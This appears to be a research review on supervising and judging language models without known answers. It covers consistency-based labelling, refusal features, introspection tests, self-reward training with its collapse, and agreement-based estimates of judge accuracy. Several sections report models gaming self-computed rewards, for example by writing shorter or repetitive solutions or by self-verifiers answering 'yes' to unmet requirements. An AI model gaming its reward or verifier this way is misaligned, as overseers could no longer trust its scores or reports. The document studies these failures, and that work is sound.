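Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4, which leaves four ways to label them. One way favours both honesty and cheating, and another favours neither. In these two cases, the labels on one pair don't help to predict the labels on the other. If the model gave each label a probability of 0.3, the four logarithms would add up to about −4.8. If the labels favour the dishonest option in both pairs, they are at least consistent, and probabilities of 0.6 would give −2.0. If they favour the honest option in both pairs, they also fit what people usually mean by "harmless", and probabilities of 0.9 would give −0.4. So ICM, unlike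 CCS, can determine which label should be "True", because the model has learned from text how people use the words in the claims.

The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step it labels one more claim, or relabels an old one, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama models trained on ICM's labels, of the same models trained on other labels, and of CCS.

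| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| More helpful and harmless response | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Sex of a blog's author | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | not reported |

Each reference label for helpfulness came from one person, while a majority of four people decided the right answers in the test. Human readers scored only 60% on the task about blogs. The reference labels for mathematics came partly from a learned judge, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the steps of each solution with those of a known correct one.

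The results on TruthfulQA are some evidence that the method doesn't just label popular beliefs as true. Its questions are about things many people get wrong, so a method that did that should do badly on them. But the questions had been public since 2021, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama had seen them in training.

The researchers had better control over the data in their largest experiment, where ICM used Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses and produced a reward model for a chat assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with professional human labels. It did better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good. However, another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants, so its mistakes could affect the comparison.

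#### Where ICM gets its standard

Wen and colleagues also started the search from labels that were all wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. So the starting labels contribute little, and the standard must come mainly from the pretrained model. That helps if the model already has the concept we want. To show what happens when it doesn't, the researchers invented a reader who likes poems about the sun, and counted the poem that mentions "sun" as the better one in each pair. ICM, prompted only to choose the better poem, did no better than chance. Making the labels consistent couldn't help, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

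*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that have a short description under the pretrained model, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. It classes the whole process as semi-supervised, although the optimisation itself uses no labels. This seems right because people wrote the text from which the model learned what "true" and "harmless" mean, even though nobody labelled the examples for ICM.

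Wen and colleagues think their measure of predictability answers Farquhar's objection, since "Banana" and "Shed" don't make labels on unrelated claims easier to predict. But the measure may not exclude a consistent set of false beliefs. A convinced homeopath's labels for a hundred medical claims would also be easy to predict from one another. ICM would select the correct labels only if the model connects the word "true" more strongly with medicine than with homeopathy. It probably does, but on a subject where most of the text is wrong in the same way, the model could connect "true" more strongly with the false claims. An experiment with planted opinions like Alice's would help show how serious this problem is.

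### Familiar names and the default refusal

Some monitors form inside a model during training, without anyone designing them. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline are active by default, but features that respond to familiar names can suppress the ones for declining. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model made up a sport for him.

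In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some responded to known players, films, cities and songs alike, and others to unknown ones. Changing these features could make a model refuse questions about famous people or invent facts about people who didn't exist.

This monitor avoids the checker's dilemma because it doesn't examine the answer. It can run before there is an answer, and needs only a sign of whether the name appeared often enough in the model's training data. But a model can recognize a name without having learned the relevant fact. When Anthropic's researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had apparently suppressed the refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers. The same could happen with a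 well-known engineer and the Rosenblatt Award. The signal depends only on the engineer's name, so it would be equally strong whether or not he had won the award.

### Can a model report its own states?

A model that could report on its own activations might make probes unnecessary. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can do this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He told the model that he might add such a pattern to its activations, then did so during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and identified it. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the best layer and strength. In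 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

In this setting, a positive report is therefore good evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report is not good evidence that there was none. If half of all trials included an injection, the model would miss 80% of them and report none in the rest, so about 44% of the trials without a report would have included an injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to its earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. This resembles Levelt's theory of speech, in which speakers compare a word with what they intended. The model seems to compare the word with a record of its own earlier state,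 which can reveal a word that doesn't fit the record but not a mistake in the record itself.

Daria Zakharova, a philosopher, doubts that anything of this kind is introspection. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, criticises what she calls the lightweight account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She makes three objections:

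- Introspection requires a subject that persists while it examines its thoughts, and language models have no such subject. A fictional character's diary may read like introspection, but the character isn't introspecting.
- When people introspect, they can't be mistaken about whose state it is. Someone who feels pain may be wrong about its cause, but not about who is feeling it. A language model relies on information that could equally be about another system.
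- Many systems that nobody would call introspective monitor and regulate themselves, so the lightweight account includes far too much.

Zakharova illustrates the second objection with an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, in which a model estimated its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. She argues that the model could have inferred this from the text it had already produced, just as it could infer another model's temperature from that model's text. Injected concepts are harder to explain this way, because in a successful trial the model reports the injection before the concept has influenced any text it could read. Her other two objections still apply. However, judging answers may not require introspection in her sense, just as a thermostat can measure a room's temperature correctly without having a self. A judge would need its reports to depend on whether an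 answer is correct, which is a different ability from noticing an injected thought about bread.

### Which part holds the belief?

In a well-known illusion, a cylinder casts a shadow on a chessboard, and a light square in the shadow looks much lighter than a dark square outside it, although both are printed in the same grey. A viewer who has measured the squares will say they are the same but still see them as different. Her speech and her visual system therefore give conflicting evidence about what her brain represents. Saying that she knows the truth while her brain shows her a false picture would again assume a little viewer behind her eyes.

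A language model can give conflicting answers about whether a claim is true. A probe on an early layer may classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, a probe on a middle layer may classify it as false, and the model may agree with a user who asserts it. People who look for what the model "really" believes assume that one of these answers represents its belief, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show that its answer does. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what he believes.

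They take a better test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An internal pattern represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern can be wrong. The uncle's own bad forecasts pass because he buys shares based on them, but the reversed forecasts fail. Researchers can apply this test to a probe by changing the pattern the probe reads and checking whether the model's answers change, much as Anthropic's researchers did with familiar names.

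The test may still leave more than one candidate. The viewer relies on what she sees when she picks a matching paint, and on her measurement when she bets that the squares are the same. A language model may likewise use one representation of a claim to continue a story and another to answer an exam question, and there may be no further fact about which one is its belief. Someone judging the answers can leave that open and look for the representation that matches the facts most often, but to find it they need some questions whose answers they already have.

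## Models trained on their own verdicts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program usually compares a model's final answer with an answer key and rewards a match. But known answers are expensive to collect, and nobody may have them for the hardest questions. Self-reward methods instead compute the reward from the model's own answers, confidence or verdicts. The model is then its own judge, so every update changes both its answers and how it judges them.

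### One training step with a majority vote

The simplest self-reward is a vote among the model's own answers, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare it with several other methods. A training step works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, each a separate random sample. Suppose it writes eight, which end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 9 and 30.
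2. A program takes the commonest answer, 12, as the label.
3. Each solution that ends in 12 gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.625, from each reward. This leaves +0.375 for the five solutions that end in 12 and −0.625 for the other three.
5. The update makes solutions with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable.

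In practice, each update combines many problems. If all eight solutions to a problem agree, every value in step 4 is zero and that problem contributes nothing to the update. None of the steps uses the right answer, so if it was 7, the model has become less likely to give it.

### Rewards from confidence and from the model's own verdict

A confidence reward uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. One version is their average logarithm:

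$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Another version multiplies the probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.35 for a solution of ten tokens but only about 0.00003 for one of a hundred, so this version favours short solutions. The average doesn't have that bias, but a model can raise it by repeating a phrase, since repeated text is easy to predict. He and colleagues saw both problems in training. Models rewarded for the product wrote ever shorter solutions, and models rewarded for low uncertainty filled theirs with repetition.

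Votes and confidence scores, like conflict signals in speech, measure how settled a system is on an answer. But using them as rewards also trains the model to be more settled.

A third kind of reward comes from self-verification. The model is given the problem and its own solution and asked whether the solution is correct, and a "yes" earns a reward of 1. This could add information if checking solutions is easier for the model than producing them.

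### Sharpening

Training on majority votes makes the model's favourite answers more probable, an effect called sharpening. Suppose the favourite answer to a problem has probability $p$, and a penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages the new model from differing too much from the current one. He and colleagues show that the best response to this reward gives the favourite a probability of

$$p' = \frac{p \, e^{1/\beta}}{p \, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

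If $\beta$ is 1, each round multiplies the odds of the favourite answer by about 2.72. The table starts with a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and a different answer 40%.

| Round | Probability of favourite | Accuracy if favourite is right | Accuracy if the other is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% |

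The formula is the same in both cases because it has no term for which answer is right. A real update goes only part of the way towards $p'$. The argument also assumes that the favourite never changes and that the penalty in each round applies to distance from the latest model. If it always applied to distance from the original model, the probability in this example would stop at 80%.

He and colleagues tested the prediction on four problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer to each problem made up 7–15% of the samples at first and more than 98% after 50 steps, and it never changed. In another experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other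 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy considerably. Suppose a model's most frequent answer is right on 70 of 100 problems, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 20% of the time. Complete sharpening raises its average accuracy from 48% to 70%, but the model will then never solve the other 30. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a loss of this kind. Three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while the accuracy of a single answer stayed flat or rose.

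### How wrong labels can give mostly right rewards

Gupta and Joshi also report a surprising result from Zuo and colleagues. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because a wrong solution that differs from the label correctly gets 0, even if the label is wrong too. For example, if 10% of the samples give the right answer and 15% give the most common answer, which is wrong, the other 75% still correctly get 0.

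| Final answer | Share of samples | Reward given | Reward deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong majority answer | 15% | 1 | 0 |
| Other wrong answers | 75% | 0 | 0 |

Three quarters of the samples receive the correct reward, but every sample that receives a 1 is wrong, so training on this problem alone would still teach the model the wrong answer. Subtracting the average reward of 0.15 leaves the wrong majority answer with +0.85 and every other answer, including the right one, with −0.15.

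In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, the 37% of problems with correct labels had no wrong rewards. If each problem had the same number of samples, about 87% of the rewards on the remaining problems must have been right to reach 92% overall. A reward on those problems was wrong only when the sample gave the majority answer or the right answer, so these two answers together made up only about 13% of the samples, and the rest must have been scattered across other answers.

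As the model's answers become less scattered, the rewards become less accurate. When 90% of the samples give the same wrong answer, at most 10% of the rewards on that problem are correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards in one of He and colleagues' majority-vote runs fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward the model received kept rising.

### Collapse

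Long training runs end much worse than sharpening alone would explain. Sharpening strengthens correct majority answers as well as wrong ones, so the damage it does should be limited.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once rewarding it for matching the majority vote among its own answers and once for matching the correct answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained on votes at first did at least as well as the other. Then its accuracy fell while its reward for matching the majority kept rising. The researchers also tested five kinds of self-reward, varying four settings, including the number of samples and the strength of the penalty. Nearly all runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 training steps.

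Two other models failed sooner. The share of correct rewards fell to almost zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed above 0.8 for a Qwen model of similar size that had already been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

He et al. suggest choosing models for ordinary training by how long they take to collapse, because the models that lasted longest also gained most from training with correct answers. They say this test needs no correct answers. But they define collapse as the step at which the share of rewards that are correct drops below 1%, and nobody can measure that share without the correct answers.

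Training was also stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems, but with sets of 512 or more, accuracy consistently fell while reward rose. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each, so each problem came up 600 times in the smallest set but only about 38 times in a set of 512. The model improved on competition problems even when nearly all the majority labels in a set of 32 were wrong. This counts against the idea that collapse is just the sharpening of individual problems, which should have hurt the smallest set most. He and colleagues suspect that a small set changes the model only locally, and they measured a smaller overall change from the original model with small sets.

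#### A bias shared by many problems

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of set size with a simple mathematical model. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds that the model answers + to problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The number $u_i$ is specific to that problem, while $v$ is a bias that affects all of them, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this bias.

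Suppose half of the problems lean towards + and half towards −. If one update happens to include more + majorities, training raises $v$ slightly. This makes + more likely on every problem, so later votes produce more + majorities and raise $v$ again. Meanwhile, training also strengthens each problem's own preference, and if that becomes strong enough, the bias can no longer reverse it. But with more problems, each $u_i$ gets trained less often, while every update still trains $v$. Above a critical number of problems, the shared bias wins:

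$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $G$ depends on how confident the model is at the start. If it samples three answers per problem and its most likely answer has a probability of 62%, $G$ is about 0.51. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the formula gives a critical number of about 510 problems, and the simulations gave about 536. If the probability of the most likely answer starts above roughly 79% on every problem, the simple model never collapses. In the simulations, the majority was right on 80% of the problems at the start, but above the critical number, accuracy fell to chance as the model came to give every problem the same answer.

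Ding also trained a small Transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to tell whether three digits have a larger sum than three others. The network never collapsed when its design ruled out a shared bias, but it did when Ding added one back. This is good evidence that shared bias caused the collapse in that network, although predictions made from the network before training were right in only 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk. Rewarding the network for using both answers equally often kept the answers balanced but didn't save its accuracy, because they came to follow another pattern unrelated to the sums. Testing the theory on a language model would require measuring the strength of its shared biases.

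### Verifiers that accept everything

A tendency to answer "yes" is a shared bias too. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist of requirements. Command R7B wrote a response, then judged yes or no whether it met each requirement, and the reward was the share of requirements it marked "yes".

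After 400 steps, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following marked by fixed rules, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". Suppose a response meets two of three requirements and the verdicts are accurate, so the reward is 2/3. The model can get the full reward either by writing a response that meets all three or by saying "yes" to the third requirement when it hasn't been met. The same weights produce the response and the verdict, and both changes raise the reward by the same amount.

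Keeping the verifier fixed prevents this kind of drift, but it didn't make the verdicts useful. When a fixed copy of the original model judged the checklists, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. With GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, as the judge, it was 82.4%.

Dash and colleagues then let the model judge itself again, with three safeguards. They trained it on examples with known correct verdicts, added some of its recent responses labelled by its own clearest verdicts, and penalised "yes" votes on responses that had not passed every item. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain. The first safeguard relied on correct labels from outside the model.

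#### Self-verification on number puzzles

He and colleagues had more success with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. Two Qwen3 base models trained on 4,000 puzzles with their own yes-or-no verdicts as rewards, and became more accurate than the same models trained on a confidence reward. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200 but then recovered and stayed above one half, while the number of correct solutions kept rising.

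The rise in correct solutions is the important result. Getting more than half of the rewards right means little, because a verifier that accepts every solution would get 80% of them right if 80% of the solutions were correct.

He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, but this is only partly justified. The rules of arithmetic don't depend on the model, but the model applies them using weights that training keeps changing. A program that evaluated the expression would be external in a stronger sense. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80% with either prompt.

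### How much outside checking prevents collapse

Gupta and Joshi report that a small amount of outside information prevented collapse in one study. Correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they labeled a random 20%.

This may be because most randomly assigned labels go to problems whose majority label is already correct. Suppose 300 of 1,000 majority labels are wrong and we can buy 200 correct ones. Choosing problems at random would fix about 60 errors, while choosing only problems with wrong labels would fix 200. But that would require knowing which labels are wrong. A narrow majority is an obvious warning sign, but checking only those cases would miss errors with large majorities.

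Another study in the review used Lean, the proof checker, to test majority answers before rewarding them. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40, against 35.56 when trained with correct answers, and the results for two other models were similarly close. About 15% of the answers the check accepted were wrong (its precision was 84.5%). The method needed no human labels, whereas the earlier approach needed them for a fifth of the problems, but it required checking majority answers throughout training.

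Even a poor outside check can be useful if it doesn't decide the outcome alone. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with outside tools whose precision was only 25 to 39%. When its verdicts were used to weight votes, training beat a plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verdicts to discard answers made results worse.

Methods that try to stabilise self-reward without an outside check have delayed collapse, but Gupta and Joshi note that these methods can't correct a consensus that is consistently wrong.

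### Are the gains real?

One reason for doubt is that some models improve with almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The test problems may have been in the Qwen model's training data. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A gain on such a test may come from recall, or from habits learned earlier that any further training brings out.

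In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in percent, on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Dual consensus | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

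Majority voting achieved about four fifths of the gain from training on correct answers on the smaller Qwen model, but only about an eighth on Llama. Du and colleagues' own method, dual consensus, temporarily trains a copy of the model away from its most common responses and samples again. It then chooses the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares before and after that training. An answer that falls from 60% to 10% scores 0.17, so it loses to one that stays at 30% and scores 0.30. Dual consensus nearly matched training on correct answers on Llama without any outside labels, so majority voting apparently missed useful information in the model.

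*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) makes the best case that self-reward does more than sharpen individual answers. The paper points out that an update combines many problems, and that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effects of wrong labels may therefore largely cancel out. If 100 problems each push the model one unit in the same useful direction and one unit in a random direction, the useful pushes add up to 100 and the random ones to only about 10.

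In five models, updates based on majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates based on correct answers, within the margin of error, after correcting for the random choice of problems. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct rewards left the direction unchanged. Reversing the same share by a rule that rejected the longest correct solutions and accepted the shortest incorrect ones reduced the cosine between the updates from about 1 to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. So whether the errors followed a common pattern mattered more than how many there were.

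Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on majority votes. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After training, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as a fresh set of samples would change by chance. The model hadn't trained on those problems, so the improvement must have come from something it learned on other problems, not from sharpening its answers to these one by one.

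But most of the gain was in the reliability of single answers. On MATH-500, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points, and training on correct labels raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. So much of what the model learned from majority votes was to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by vote.

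These results are compatible with the evidence of collapse, because they cover only 20 steps. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of successive updates were already slightly correlated and added up slightly faster than random errors would. Over hundreds of steps, this correlation could produce the kind of shared bias Ding describes.

Self-reward can therefore improve skills the model already partly has, and some of these skills can transfer to new problems. A model that learns to check its arithmetic on one problem may do better on the next. Self-reward seems less able to teach the model a fact it lacks. If most of its samples give the wrong name for the winner of the Rosenblatt Award, a majority vote will reward that name, and practice on other questions can't provide the right one.

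## Judges that check one another

A vote among one model's answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. A judge built from a different model may not make that mistake, and then the two will disagree. Disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two judges mark the same 20 answers as correct or incorrect and give different verdicts on 12 of them. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of the 12, so together they have made at least 12 errors in 40 verdicts, and their average accuracy is at most 70%.

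More generally, if two judges with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ disagree on a share $d$ of the items, then

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} \leq 1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

This holds for any number of possible verdicts, as long as each item has only one right verdict, and whether or not the judges tend to make the same mistakes. But if two judges agree on all 20 answers, the formula allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

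### An alarm that needs no answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this reasoning into an alarm that monitors judges without adding another judge, which would need monitoring too. Someone sets a requirement, such as that every judge must be right on more than half of the items of each type. A program then goes through every possible answer key, described by how many items have each answer, and works out how many right verdicts each judge could have given. If no key lets all the judges meet the requirement, at least one has failed, and the alarm goes off. False alarms are impossible if each item has a right answer.

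His example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a grader decides whether response a or response b is better, or calls a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and a vote among the people who built the benchmark. One grader chose a 5 times, b 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose a 4 times, b 18 times and a tie 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that under no answer key could both be right on more than half of the items of each type. However, this key is a counterexample:

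| Right answer | Items | First grader right | Second grader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 5 (71%) | 4 (57%) |
| b | 13 | 10 (77%) | 13 (100%) |
| tie | 5 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |

The first grader's five remaining verdicts are ties, given to two "a" items and three "b" items. The second grader's five remaining verdicts are "b", given to three "a" items and two "tie" items. The key also fits the paper's figures for how often each pair of verdicts occurred on the same item. So the alarm should not go off at 50%, or at the 46% given in his longer paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025).

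The method itself is sound, and it would detect a failure if the requirement were that both graders be right on more than two thirds of each type of item. The second grader chose "a" only 4 times, so it could meet this requirement only if there were at most 5 "a" items. Its 3 ties allow at most 4 tied items, and the first grader's 10 choices of "b" allow at most 14 "b" items. These limits add up to 23 items, but there were 25.

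Corrada-Emmanuel compared the graders with the votes of human experts and found that each had been right on less than half of at least one type. Both had therefore failed the requirement, but their disagreements with each other weren't enough to prove it.

The alarm can't identify which judge has failed, because different possible answer keys may implicate different judges. The test itself may also be at fault, if some items have no right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same logic to people. Human experts agree on about 80% of the MT-Bench comparisons, so two typical experts can't both be right on more than 90%. He thinks anyone who builds an answer key from experts who disagree should report what the disagreements imply about the experts' accuracy.

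### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With one further assumption, agreement among judges can provide estimates of their accuracy and not only an upper limit. Statisticians developed the method for medicine, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true state of the patient. Applied to judges, the procedure works roughly like this:

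1. Give each item a provisional answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

The simplest version assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the true answer, one judge's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. If so, judges can agree more often than chance only because their verdicts depend on the true answer, so the amount of agreement shows how accurate they are.

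For three judges, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on true and false items. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a_{12} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

If we double this and subtract 1, the result is a simple product:

$$c_{12} = 2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ removes judges 2 and 3 and leaves $(2p_1 - 1)^2$. Therefore

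$$p_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}}}\right)$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the items, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then the three values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The fraction under the root is 0.64 and its root is 0.8, so judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, using only the verdicts and no known answers.

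The square root can also be negative, which gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. These produce exactly the same agreements, because the judges still agree on the same items if we reverse every verdict. To choose between the solutions, we have to assume that the judges are better than chance. This is usually a safe assumption, but it comes from outside the verdicts. On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, all three judges could be worse than chance, and the formula would then give an accuracy of 90% for a judge whose true accuracy was 10%.

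The estimates can also be unstable. With only 100 items, chance could easily lower the agreement between judges 2 and 3 from 62% to 57%. The formula would then give judge 1 an accuracy of 102%.

#### Two tests and two populations

Two judges can be enough if they both assess two groups with different shares of positive cases. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows this for medical tests. Each group gives three independent numbers, because there are four possible pairs of results and their shares must add up to 1. The two groups therefore give six numbers for six unknowns: the share of sick people in each group and two error rates for each test. The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are conditionally independent and that each test has the same error rates in both groups. It also has a second solution, in which sick and healthy are swapped, and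 Hui and Walter rule it out using prior knowledge about the standard test.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the older test missed 3.4% of cases and the newer one 3.1%. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates are close to these figures, but the comparison covers only missed cases, not false alarms. The close match is also somewhat surprising, because they say that independence is reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and these were both skin tests.

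For AI judges, the two groups could be answers from a weak model and answers from a strong one. But a judge is unlikely to have the same error rates for both, because Song and colleagues found that a stronger model's errors are harder to detect.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose the three judges still have true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but judges 1 and 2 learned from much of the same text. They are both wrong on 7.5% of the items, instead of the 2% we would expect from independent errors. This raises their agreement from 74% to 85%, and the other two agreements stay the same. The formula now gives these estimates:

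| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 67% |

Because judges 1 and 2 share errors, they look more accurate than they are, while judge 3, whose errors are independent, looks less accurate. Torrance (1994) found the same pattern for medical observers. The method underestimates the error rates of observers whose errors depend on one another and overestimates those of independent observers in the same group. A developer who weighted the judges' votes by these estimates would give too much weight to judges 1 and 2.

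The data may not show that this has happened. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, point out that with three tests, the results alone cannot show whether the tests are conditionally independent. With four or more, statisticians can try to model the dependence, but different models often fit the data about equally well.

Pepe and Janes tried the method on three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true condition was known. It estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, when the real figure was 42%, and it made all three tests look more accurate than they were. It also gave anyone with at least two positive tests at least a 78% chance of being impaired. But counting all these people as impaired would have misclassified 42% of those with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing, so only about 55% of the people with two or more positive tests were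 impaired.

Torrance‐Rynard found in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* that the bias from such errors is often fairly small, but can be more serious when the condition is rare and the tests give many false positives. A judge that looks for rare but dangerous outputs could easily be in that position.

Pepe and Janes also mention the older criticism that the method estimates how accurately a test detects a disease that nobody has defined. The equations apply to anything that makes the verdicts agree. If three judges are supposed to assess essay quality but all respond to polish, and their errors about polish are independent, the formula will correctly estimate how well they detect polish. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that users of the method must justify their assumptions,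 partly with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. For learned judges, that would mean defining what makes a verdict right and finding out what the judges learned from.

#### What agreement between language models is worth

When two judges tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two yes-or-no judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the items, and 94% of their shared verdicts are right. If instead they are both wrong on 12% of the items, they agree on 84%, but only 86% of their shared verdicts are right.

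Choosing judges from different developers can reduce the errors they share. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) cites a study by Verga and colleagues (2024) in which a panel of smaller models from different families matched human judgments better than a single large judge did, at about a seventh of the cost. This suggests that the models made partly different errors, but it doesn't measure how many they still shared. Measuring that requires known answers, so that we can compare how often two judges are both wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were independent.

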